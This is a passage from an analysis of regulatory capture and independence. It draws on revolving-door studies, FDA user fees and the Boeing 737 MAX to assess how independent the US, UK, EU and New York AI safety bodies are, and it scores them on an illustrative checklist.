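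The comparison between the patent office and the SEC is suggestive but weak, because the agencies differ in other ways. Law firms that file patent applications benefit from lenient examiners, whereas law firms that defend companies can benefit from a strict SEC. The patent study also isolated decisions involving each examiner's future employer, which most of the SEC results did not. A better test would compare decisions within one agency that a second official had independently checked with decisions that had not been checked. If leniency towards future employers disappeared in the checked decisions, supervision would be the likely reason.

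More recent research has not settled the matter. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang find that officials who later move to industry do not show the leniency or inaction that capture would predict, and conclude that these officials try to build their competence and reputation before they leave. Studies of an official's work as a whole usually produce this result, but it does not rule out favours for a single employer.

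### Results that do not fit

Some findings do not fit the pattern of people doing good work overall while favouring one employer. Kempf (2017) cites a study of stock analysts by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), which found that the analysts whom companies appointed to their boards were too sympathetic to management and worse at their job than their peers. The companies do not seem to have chosen them for proven skill. Friendliness may matter more for a board seat than for a technical job, because board members help to supervise managers, who might prefer a friendly supervisor.

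The SEC study contains exceptions too. deHaan and colleagues identified six situations in which lawyers should have had especially strong reasons to please a future employer. They found some evidence of weaker enforcement in two of them, when lawyers worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, and when they later joined a law firm that already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, an employer might have valued a lawyer's connections more than skill in court. The evidence appeared in only some measures of toughness, so it may be partly chance.

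Public scrutiny does not always prevent favouritism. According to Lucca and colleagues, Cohen's study of communications commissioners found that those who went on to work in the industry shifted their votes towards it in their final year. Commissioners' votes are much easier to observe than a patent examiner's reasoning, but outsiders who see a vote may still not know whether it was wrong, especially on a policy question with no agreed answer. Making a decision public may do little to restrain an official unless someone can also check it against a standard.

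The desire to avoid criticism can produce some of the same behaviour as the hope of a job in industry. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) studied the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. She argued that officials who want to avoid criticism make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. Her data were consistent with this hypothesis, and she rejected the capture hypothesis. Such an official might give in to a company that complains loudly even with no prospect of a job there, so a rule about later employment would not change the decision.

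## Rules that limit job moves, and what they cost

Governments can delay an official's move to an industry job, make the job less valuable, or keep the official away from decisions about past or potential employers, though they cannot stop officials from hoping for such jobs.

| Rule | How it limits influence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period on jobs | Delays the industry job, so it is worth less to a serving official | The official can still hope for the job |
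| Cooling-off period on lobbying | Stops a firm from buying access to the official's old colleagues | The official can join the firm and advise it privately |
| Recusal | Keeps an official out of decisions about a past or likely future employer | Colleagues who know about the tie may make the decision |
| Sale of shares and options | Ends the official's financial stake in the firm | Loyalty, shared outlook and hopes of returning |
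| Disclosure | Helps outsiders look for bias | The official can still make the move |
| Higher public pay | Narrows the gap with industry pay | Rich firms can still outbid the government |

### The rules in force

American law mostly restricts what former federal officials do, not where they work. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) set out the main bans, in section 207 of the federal criminal code, in *Closing the Revolving Door*. Former officials may not contact their old agency on an employer's behalf:

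- ever, about matters they worked on personally;
- for two years, about matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year;
- for one year, about anything at all, if they were senior.

Senior officials also may not represent or advise foreign entities for a year after they leave government. Officials count as senior if their basic pay, excluding bonuses and location supplements, meets a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. The Justice Department enforces the bans, and a wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

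A senior tester at the US center could therefore join an AI company the day after leaving and work on its models. For a year she could not email her former colleagues on the company's behalf, but she could tell a coworker at the company what to write to them.

Section 208 bars serving officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, such as shares in an affected company. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that they must also recuse themselves while negotiating a job with such a company. Federal ethics regulations generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a recent employer for one year, unless the agency authorises the work. One year may be too short, since the SEC accountants who missed errors in their old firm's audits took years to lose the bias.

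Recusal works best when an agency oversees many firms. If an agency tests models from three companies, a recruit from one of them may have to avoid a third of the work. Selling shares avoids this problem, and some laws require it. One state statute, in a collection held by the Missouri Public Service Commission, says that utility commissioners who involuntarily acquire shares in a regulated company must sell them within a reasonable time or lose their post.

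British rules can delay a former civil servant's move to a new job. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves and normally for one year after a more junior one does. They also cover people on fixed-term contracts. Permanent secretaries and directors general, the two most senior grades, need approval for any new job. Others need it only in some cases, such as when they had official dealings with the prospective employer in their last two years of service. A civil servant who had tested a company's models would normally need approval to join it.

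The government can impose a waiting period of up to two years, ban lobbying or keep a departing official out of parts of the new employer's business. Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months, and both top grades normally face a two-year lobbying ban. Departments may pay officials who have to wait if there is no other work for them.

ACOBA, an advisory committee, used to review the most senior cases. The government closed it on 13 October 2025 and moved its work on former officials to the Civil Service Commission and its work on former ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, according to *ACOBA's closure* (2025). The Commission advises on officials in the top two grades, but the prime minister usually has the final say on them, and departments decide about everyone else. These rules are meant to protect independence from industry, but they also give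 politicians some control over regulators' later careers.

The British rules are also hard to enforce. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott 2026) reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, found no meaningful sanctions for breaking them. The Commission recommended that the government explore penalties, including for the employers, but warned that legally enforceable rules could deter talented people from joining. On 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published its own recommendations for modernising the system, two months after it published the first audit of how departments handle applications from less senior staff.

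Those less senior staff probably include most of the people who test AI models. Departments must publish summaries of decisions about senior civil servants but need not do so for junior ones, so outsiders cannot tell from the published decisions how many testers left for AI companies.

Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires former European Commission officials to report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if the job relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests. If the Commission does not reply within 30 working days, the official may take the job. Former senior officials are also banned, in principle, from lobbying their old colleagues for 12 months about matters they were responsible for. The Commission decides these cases itself, without an outside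 body.

### What officials give up to avoid a ban

Researchers can use the American pay threshold to measure how much officials value a future job while they are still in government. Officials who earn less than the threshold are exempt from the one-year ban, so those who want the option of such a job have a reason to turn down a pay rise that would put them above it.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained almost 22 million annual pay records for federal employees from 2004 to 2021. For each of 166 agencies, they estimated how many people would have earned each salary if the threshold had not existed. In 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, unusually many people earned just under the threshold.

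In those agencies, about 49% of the people whose pay would otherwise have been just over the threshold stayed below it. The paper's abstract calls them 49% of "the regulators", but the figure excludes staff who earned far less and had no decision to make. The person who was only just willing to stay below the threshold gave up about $6,400 a year in pay.

In the simplest version of their model, the largest share of pay that an official would sacrifice is:

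Δw / w = λθτ / (r − μ)

- **λ** is the yearly chance of a job offer from industry.
- **θ** is how attractive industry pay is compared with public pay.
- **τ** is the fraction of that industry pay that the ban destroys.
- **r − μ** is the discount rate minus the growth rate of pay.

Suppose the yearly chance of an offer is 5%, industry pays 1.5 times as much, the ban reduces the value of that pay by 2%, and r − μ is also 2%. The official would give up 7.5% of her salary to avoid the ban. If industry paid five times as much, as an AI company might, she would give up 25%. But the ban may reduce an engineer's value less than a lawyer's, because a company can use her technical skills without her calling the agency.

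SEC staff were exempt from this restriction until 2013, and their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Other features of the pay scale cannot easily explain that timing.

The change at the SEC is also the best evidence here on how a restriction affects decisions. Once the restriction applied, lawyers above the threshold increased their enforcement activity compared with those below it. This supports the quid pro quo hypothesis, since the lawyers became tougher when industry jobs became less valuable to them. The result seems to conflict with the tougher outcomes that deHaan and colleagues found among SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms, but those lawyers could have fought hard in the cases they filed and still filed fewer cases.

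Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that the 33 agencies issued fewer and less burdensome rules than the others. This is weaker evidence of leniency, because the agencies differ in many other ways.

Their simulations suggest that changing the length of the ban would have little effect. A two-year ban would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These figures depend heavily on the model. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarizes a draft from six months earlier, reported that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2%, four times the 0.5% estimate.

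The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law imposed a one-year contact ban on those who earned at least 75% of a member's salary. A rule based on pay can therefore discourage promotion among the people who most want to leave. The British rules are harder to avoid this way because they depend partly on which firms an official dealt with.

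### Whether restrictions deter good people

State laws that restrict the jobs regulators can take after leaving office appear to change who serves, but evidence that they change decisions is mixed. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied electricity prices from 1960 to 1996, when American states adopted such laws at different times. If the laws made utility commissioners less friendly to electricity companies, prices in the states that adopted them should have fallen relative to other states.

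Residential and commercial prices did not change significantly. Industrial prices were 5–9% lower in the first four years after a law passed, but the effect then disappeared. Law and Long suggest that commissioners eventually had to let electricity companies pass on rising costs, or that the companies found other ways to influence the commissioners. Large industrial customers may also have gained influence when the electricity companies lost it, so the temporary fall is not clear evidence of better regulation.

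A small sample of 97 former commissioners showed larger differences. Commissioners barred by state law from working on their old cases had served about three years less (the average was 6.6 years) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job afterwards. A companion paper, *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise. However, these states may have attracted different people for other reasons.

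Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, used data from 1968 to 2022 to compare states that adopted revolving-door laws for legislators with states that had not, before and after the laws passed. The laws reduced the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from 6.1% to about 2.2%. But the number of new candidates also fell by about 15%, with the steepest decline among moderates and independents. The results for candidates' ability were mixed.

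Sitting legislators became more likely to run again after the laws passed, whereas utility commissioners served shorter terms. The design of the rules may explain the difference. A fixed waiting period gives officials a reason to stay because it delays the reward for leaving. But if officials are banned from working on their old cases, they have a reason to leave early, since the ban covers more work with every year in office. An AI tester under a case-based ban might likewise prefer to leave before having tested every likely employer's models.

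Restrictions do not always attract less qualified people. In Italy, such rules raised the average education level of local politicians, according to a study by Gamalerio and Trombetta that Fisman and colleagues cite. Those rules covered jobs in state-owned firms and the bureaucracy, which may have appealed most to politicians with few other options. In the United States, firms may pay the most able former politicians the most, so a restriction would cost those people more.

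### The price for an AI engineer

None of these studies covers engineers who could earn several times their public salary. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the annual pay of high-quality AI engineers at roughly $1 million. Consider an engineer who leaves an AI company for a public testing body, stays for three years and wants to return to the industry. Apart from Thomas's benchmark, the figures are assumptions:

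- The testing body pays $200,000 a year.
- During a ban on jobs at AI companies, she can earn $300,000 elsewhere.
- She owns $500,000 of her old company's shares but would have to accept 20% less in a quick sale.
- Another $1.2 million of shares will become hers over the next three years, and the company has offered to let her keep them while she is in government.

Each year of the ban costs her $700,000, the difference between $1 million and $300,000. Her public salary would have to rise by a third of a given cost to offset that cost over three years of service. The table excludes tax, inflation and changes in the share price.

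| Rule | Cost to the engineer | Rise in yearly public pay | Public salary needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year job ban | $700,000 | $233,000 | $433,000 |
| Two-year job ban | $1,400,000 | $467,000 | $667,000 |
| Selling the shares she owns | $100,000 | $33,000 | $233,000 |
| Giving up the unvested shares | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Two-year ban and loss of all shares | $2,700,000 | $900,000 | $1,100,000 |

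The rule costs her the unvested shares only because the company offered to let her keep them. An employee who resigns usually loses such shares anyway, and they are already part of the $1 million a year she gives up. But the offer also makes the rule necessary, because without the rule she would be testing the company's models while it gave her $400,000 of shares a year.

These raises would compensate the engineer only for the rules. Even without the rules, she would give up $800,000 in pay each year, not counting any shares she keeps. Anyone who accepts that pay cut must care a great deal about the work or expect it to help their career. Thomas, who argues for a self-regulatory organisation, says that in practice Congress does not allow civil servants to earn $1 million.

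Paying people only during the ban would be cheaper than raising everyone's salary. Suppose a body has 100 such engineers, each staying three years, and 30% of those who leave want to join AI companies. Raising every salary to offset a one-year ban would cost $23.3 million a year, more than twice the US center's budget. About ten people a year would leave for AI companies, so paying each of them $700,000 would cost $7 million a year. The body would have to check that the job offers were real, and voters might dislike paying former officials so much to stay away from a job.

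A job ban also removes little temptation for its price. If the engineer expected to work in industry for ten years, a one-year ban would remove a tenth of what she would gain from the job. In the earlier model, the official chose a strictness of 40 instead of 50. A one-year ban would raise that to 41 and a two-year ban to 42, whereas stronger supervision raised it to 45. Kalmenovitz and colleagues likewise suggest that stronger internal governance may do more than longer bans.

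### How strict the rules should be

The case for strict limits rests partly on the patent examiners' favouritism and on how few companies are likely to hire an AI tester. Some evidence also suggests that restrictions can improve decisions. Brancaccio and Kang (2025), whose work Fisman and colleagues summarise, studied state limits on the later jobs of officials who issue municipal bonds. The bonds became less complex under these limits, which suggests that the banks selling them had lost influence.

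The case against strict limits is that they could replace one kind of dependence with another. If a two-year ban keeps away people who have built advanced models, the remaining testers may have no personal reason to favour a company, but they may also be unable to tell when its safety tests are weak.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues for rules that vary with the agency and the new job. For AI, a government could treat a tester who becomes a company's lobbyist differently from one who joins its safety research team. A contact ban would address much of the lobbying problem with little burden on most engineers. It would do almost nothing to stop a tester from going easy on a company in the hope of a research job. Only a job ban or closer supervision would address that.

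The disagreement depends largely on how many capable people a ban would deter and how much favouritism it would prevent, and there is no good estimate of either for AI testers. Engineers who have already accepted a large pay cut may care less about a later ban than lawyers do, or the ban, on top of the pay cut, may make the job unaffordable. A testing body could measure deterrence by advertising similar posts with different waiting periods and comparing who applies. To measure favouritism, it could have a second team recheck its tests of models from companies likely to hire its staff, before and after a rule change. If experienced people stopped applying and the rechecks found at least as much leniency as before, the ban would have reduced the body's expertise without making it more independent.

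## Dependence on regulated firms for information and money

An official who has no wish to work in industry may still go easy on a firm if the agency needs something from it. The firm may pay part of the agency's costs, or hold data that officials need to do their work. Rules about officials' later jobs in industry do little about this, because the agency depends on the firm whichever officials it employs.

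### Payments that firms can withdraw

Payments from a firm threaten a regulator's independence mainly when the firm can change them after a decision it dislikes. A firm owes a compulsory levy whether the regulator clears its product or bans it, but a donor can stop giving. Some arrangements look like levies but still give firms leverage.

| Arrangement | What a firm can do after an unwelcome decision |
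|---|---|
| Permanent levy | Lobby politicians to change the law |
| Levy with terms that expire | Bargain for better terms at the next renewal |
| Fee to a regulator that the firm chose | Switch to another regulator and pay that one instead |
| Donation of money | Stop giving, or give to something else |
| Free computing power or services | Withdraw them, perhaps halfway through a project |

American banks can choose which regulator receives their fees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter, and it and the state banking departments all depend on fees from the banks they oversee. American Banker's *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, an opinion piece, argues that a bank that finds the OCC too tough can switch to another regulator. It quotes a 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits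 federal agencies for Congress. The report warned that regulators may feel pressure to favour firms to "attract and retain the regulated entities".

Researchers have therefore studied banking to learn how funding shapes a regulator's incentives, as Kisin and Manela (2014) do in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary of an early version of the comparison of federal and state supervisors, suggested that state departments may cater to banks because they rely on bank fees. The 2013 version of the comparison gave this explanation less weight. State departments differ from federal supervisors in many ways besides funding, so the gap between their ratings cannot isolate the effect of fees.

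### Drug review fees and their deadlines

The best-studied regulatory fees are those that drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For two decades before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Patients' groups and drug companies complained about delays, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and the agency promises to decide nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

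A prompt rejection also met the deadline, so the money depended on speed rather than approval. But Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain how such a condition could lower the quality of decisions. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the budget cut that follows is quick and certain, while the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear.

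They first checked whether the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 new drugs that it approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a priority drug still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold, because a late drug no longer counted towards the target. There were no such peaks in approvals before the fees began, and when the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak for those drugs moved with it.

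The claim that the hurried approvals were worse is more controversial. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had omitted many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

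His corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The first rate was therefore three times the second, down from almost five times before the correction. These percentages amount to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a handful of missing warnings could change the result noticeably.

The 2012 study followed up with 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. In simplified form, its model is:

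log(p / (1 − p)) = disease effect + βD + other factors

Here p is the probability of a later safety problem, and D is 1 if the FDA approved the drug in the last two months before its deadline and 0 otherwise. The disease effect accounts for differences in risk between drugs for different illnesses. The other factors include the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the same disease and how many drugs the company had already brought to market.

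Approval just before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. If 5% of drugs would normally get a warning, about 15% of those approved just before a deadline would. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions about labels and how to warn doctors of risks.

FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his co-authors Schick and Lanthier disputed all this in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the pattern). With corrected data and extra variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA had a reputation to defend, but its earlier criticisms had turned out to be partly right.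 The effect of deadlines on timing is well supported, but their effect on safety remains in dispute.

Even if the safety effect is real, it is evidence about deadlines more than about fees, because a tax-funded agency that lost money for every late decision might hurry just as much. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief about AI regulators, goes further than this evidence allows in linking the FDA's financial dependence to more safety withdrawals. It is also unclear whether industry gained at the public's expense, as the strict definition of capture requires. Patients' groups had wanted faster reviews too, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that later safety problems may have hurt the drug companies themselves.

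The fees also bought expertise, which makes an agency less reliant on what firms tell it. In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million in public money on drug review, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. This money paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. Fees covered 77% of the cost, up from about half in 2008.

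Several rules limit any single company's influence over this money. The FDA pools the fees, and a formula in the statute fixes the total. About 80% is meant to come from yearly charges on drugs already on sale, and 20% from new applications. The FDA may not collect fees unless Congress also provides a minimum amount of public money. This requirement keeps the agency from depending wholly on industry, but it gives politicians another way to put pressure on the agency.

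The industry as a whole has more leverage than any one company, because the programme must be renewed every five years. The current authority expires in September 2027, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, and the agency negotiates the next terms with the companies before Congress votes. In one meeting, according to minutes the FDA published, industry representatives pressed for slower fee growth and more accountability for how the agency spends the fees. The FDA released its proposed performance goals for 2028 to 2032 on 13 August 2026, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII*.

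An AI regulator could copy the FDA's pooled fees and statutory formula, but pooling works best when many companies pay. If three companies provided most of the money, one of them could have nearly as much influence over the renewal of the regulator's fee program as the whole drug industry has over the renewal of the FDA's.

### Information that firms control

A regulator with a secure budget can still depend on firms for information. Von Knebel calls the resulting danger "information capture". A firm may overwhelm officials with complex material or share only the evidence that favours it. Officials who cannot check that evidence then base their decision on the firm's account of itself. This can happen without any inducement, and the officials may believe they have been strict.

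Keeping away from firms makes this problem worse. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied what happened when an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, all of which raised their risk of failure. Local supervisors may grow too friendly with bankers, but they also collect information that a distant office misses.

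Strict examiners can also bring out information. State banks reported more bad loans after federal examinations, according to the 2012 summary of the federal–state comparison. Presumably the loans had already gone bad, and tougher examiners made the banks admit it. Bank examiners can get this information because they have regular contact with banks and a legal right to inspect their records.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

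Aircraft certification shows how dependence on firms for information can defeat a regulator with strong legal powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking that a new aircraft meets its rules. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. The advantage is that the engineers who built an aircraft know it best, and the FAA could not check every part itself.

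Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down and relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

Official investigations found that the FAA had not understood the system it was certifying. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to independently assess how Boeing planned to certify it. In 2020, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and that key FAA certification engineers said they had not known about the change.

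In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld the result of a simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot described the outcome as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee also described cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents in that role reported feeling undue pressure.

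In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of the deception, airline pilots' manuals did not mention the system.

The official findings give little support to von Knebel's claim that the disasters were partly due to the FAA's growing dependence on manufacturers' fees. Taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel provide much of the FAA's money, and the investigators concentrated on hidden information and on how the agency delegated its work. Better information would not have solved everything, since the House committee reported that career FAA officials had documented cases in which their managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's behest.

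The FAA relied on Boeing's description of MCAS when deciding how closely to review the system, and that description went out of date. An AI safety body could make the same mistake if it reviewed a company's own safety tests, or tested an early version of a model, and the company then changed the model before release. The body would need to know about the change before it could ask to examine it.

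### Access by agreement

The British and American AI safety bodies are in a weaker position than the FAA because they get access to unreleased models only by agreement. In August 2024 the US center announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the center access to major new models before and after their release, and the center would suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not specify a minimum time for testing, who would decide what to publish, or how either side could end the arrangement.

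Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published reports on both. The agreements thus produced real tests and some public results, but the reports don't show whether a company could have stopped the institutes from publishing a more damaging finding. Outsiders knew even less about the voluntary tests of August 2026, whose framework was secret at first.

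The UK institute's access also began with a voluntary promise. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to pre-release testing. The British government signed broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither is legally binding. A company that disliked the institute's last report could therefore withhold its next model, or hand it over only a few days before release, without breaking any law.

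A short testing period can influence the findings even if no one alters the report. Suppose a team needs two weeks to set up its tests and another four to look for ways around a model's safeguards. If the company allows only three weeks, the team can search for one week instead of four, and may truthfully report that it found no serious weakness. Araujo and colleagues, reviewing the first institutes in 2024, noted critics' concern that a close, productive relationship with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. A company's control over the timetable could have that effect even if every tester is impartial.

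### Company contributions to public research

AI companies also contribute to government-run research. The UK institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to fund outside research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. Its early backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing credits, as well as charities and public research funders. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, with OpenAI giving £5.6 million, and that the fund had grown to £27 million.

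OpenAI's contribution is about 21% of that total. The company said its money would not influence which projects the fund selected. That would keep OpenAI from steering the research directly, but the institute also tests OpenAI's models, and the company could decline to give again.

Computing credits can also make a research team dependent on a company, because experiments built on one cloud service may be hard to move elsewhere. Amazon, a major cloud provider, also develops AI models and is a major investor in Anthropic. But some alignment research needs more computing power than a university can afford, so refusing the credits could mean abandoning the work.

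These contributions probably give companies less leverage than their control over access does. Without OpenAI's contribution, the Alignment Project would still have had more than £21 million, and the institute could have tested models as before. But if OpenAI refused to share its next model, the institute could not test it before release, whatever its budget.

### Whether cooperation gets testers deeper access

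Unlike the British and American bodies, the EU's AI Office can legally demand information. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it is following the rules or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

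This power has limits. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so an evaluation may come after the public has started using it. The Commission also has to know what to ask for, which the FAA struggled to do with MCAS.

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that cooperation gets testers deeper access than a legal demand would. A company that expects a fine has reason to send every question to its lawyers and answer it narrowly, while one that expects help may let its engineers explain where they think the model is weakest. American aviation offers some support for this view. Pilots can report safety incidents confidentially to a system run by NASA, partly because they would be less candid with the FAA, which can punish them.

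The companies' accounts also support this. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had given the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse harmful requests. The US center found two security flaws in the company's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that it had given both bodies access to unprotected models and several versions of its safeguards, and that it redesigned part of the system after the testers found a way round the safeguards. An outsider using the public version of a model could not have done most of this work. However, a company is more likely to publicise a successful collaboration than a request it turned down.

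Other cases show that voluntary access can fail. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that several leading companies had still not given the UK institute access to their models before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Google DeepMind later told *TIME* that it had given the institute access only after the release. By then, the institute could still study the model but could no longer advise on whether to release it.

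Voluntary cooperation has given testers access to internal material that a government might not have known to request, but it has not guaranteed that they get the model in time. A legal duty could ensure timely access without stopping companies from volunteering more. Its main drawback is that engineers might stop discussing weaknesses with testers whose notes could later support a fine. It is hard to say how much candour would be lost, because the Commission's power to fine these developers is so new.

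These individual cases cannot show how often companies refuse requests. Measuring that would require a list of what each body asked for, what it received and how many days before release it arrived. Peru offers a partial precedent. According to von Knebel, its communications and energy regulators publish the comments they receive on draft rules and explain why they accepted or rejected each one.

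## How independent today's AI safety bodies are

Gilardi's index is little help in comparing public bodies that deal with advanced AI. It scores a sector 0 when a ministry regulates it directly, and the US center, the UK AI Security Institute and New York's planned office are all part of larger departments, while the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission. A shorter, less strict checklist can show which protections each body has.

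### A checklist for four bodies

The checklist below is an illustration, not an established index. It scores seven features as 0, 0.5 or 1, and scores the budget twice, once for each kind of independence.

- **Legal basis.** 1 if a statute establishes the body and gives it tasks; 0.5 if a statute gives the tasks to its parent, to carry out through the body; 0 if it has no statute.
- **Term of the head.** 1 for a fixed term of five years or more, 0.5 for a shorter one, 0 for none.
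- **Protection from dismissal.** 1 if the law lists the only permitted grounds, 0.5 if the head has the ordinary protection of a career official, 0 if superiors can dismiss the head at will.
- **Appointment.** 1 if someone outside the executive must agree, 0.5 if the executive must follow a set selection procedure, 0 if it can choose freely.
- **Budget.** For independence from politicians, 1 if the law provides a dedicated income and 0 if politicians decide the amount. For independence from industry, 1 if no company contributes, 0.5 for a compulsory levy or for donations to a side project, and 0 if donations pay for the main work.
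- **Freedom to publish.** 1 if the law lets the body publish its findings without permission, 0.5 if the law only requires a general report, 0 if it does neither.
- **Conflict-of-interest rules.** 1 if binding rules can delay or forbid a job at a regulated firm, 0.5 if the rules restrict only contacts or have no real penalties, 0 if there are none.

The scores measure formal independence, so a body gets no credit for publishing its findings by custom.

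| Feature | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office | New York office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute: 0 | No statute: 0 | AI Act, through the Commission: 0.5 | RAISE Act: 1 |
| Term of the head | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Protection from dismissal | None for the director: 0 | Ordinary civil service protection: 0.5 | Ordinary protection for EU officials: 0.5 | None: 0 |
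| Appointment | Commerce Department chooses: 0 | Civil service selection: 0.5 | Commission selection: 0.5 | Head of parent department chooses: 0 |
| Budget (politicians) | Congress decides: 0 | Ministers decide: 0 | EU budget: 0 | Levy set out in law: 1 |
| Freedom to publish | No legal right: 0 | No legal right: 0 | Commission decides: 0 | Annual report: 0.5 |
| **Average, independence from politicians** | **0** | **0.17** | **0.25** | **0.42** |
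| Budget (industry) | Public money: 1 | Public money, plus company gifts to a research fund: 0.5 | Public money: 1 | Levy on developers: 0.5 |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Limits on contacts, not jobs: 0.5 | Waiting periods without real penalties: 0.5 | Commission can forbid a job: 1 | Limits on contacts, not jobs: 0.5 |
| **Average, independence from industry** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **1.00** | **0.50** |

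Some of these scores are debatable. The superintendent who heads New York's Department of Financial Services serves at the governor's pleasure, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 202. Superintendent*. Heads of units within the department serve at the superintendent's pleasure unless civil service law provides otherwise, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 205*. If the state made the new office's head a protected civil servant, the office's score would rise to 0.50. If the director of the US center counted as an ordinary career official, the center would score 0.08 instead of 0.

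Other weights change the ranking, but only for New York:

| Weights for independence from politicians | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office | New York office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six features equal | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Three features about the head count double | 0 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Budget left out | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only the three features about the head | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

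The US center scores 0 on every feature, so it cannot rank above another body under any weights. The AI Office scores at least as high as the UK institute on every feature, so it never ranks below the institute. New York's office can rank first or joint last depending on the weights, because its statute and levy protect the organisation but not the person who runs it.

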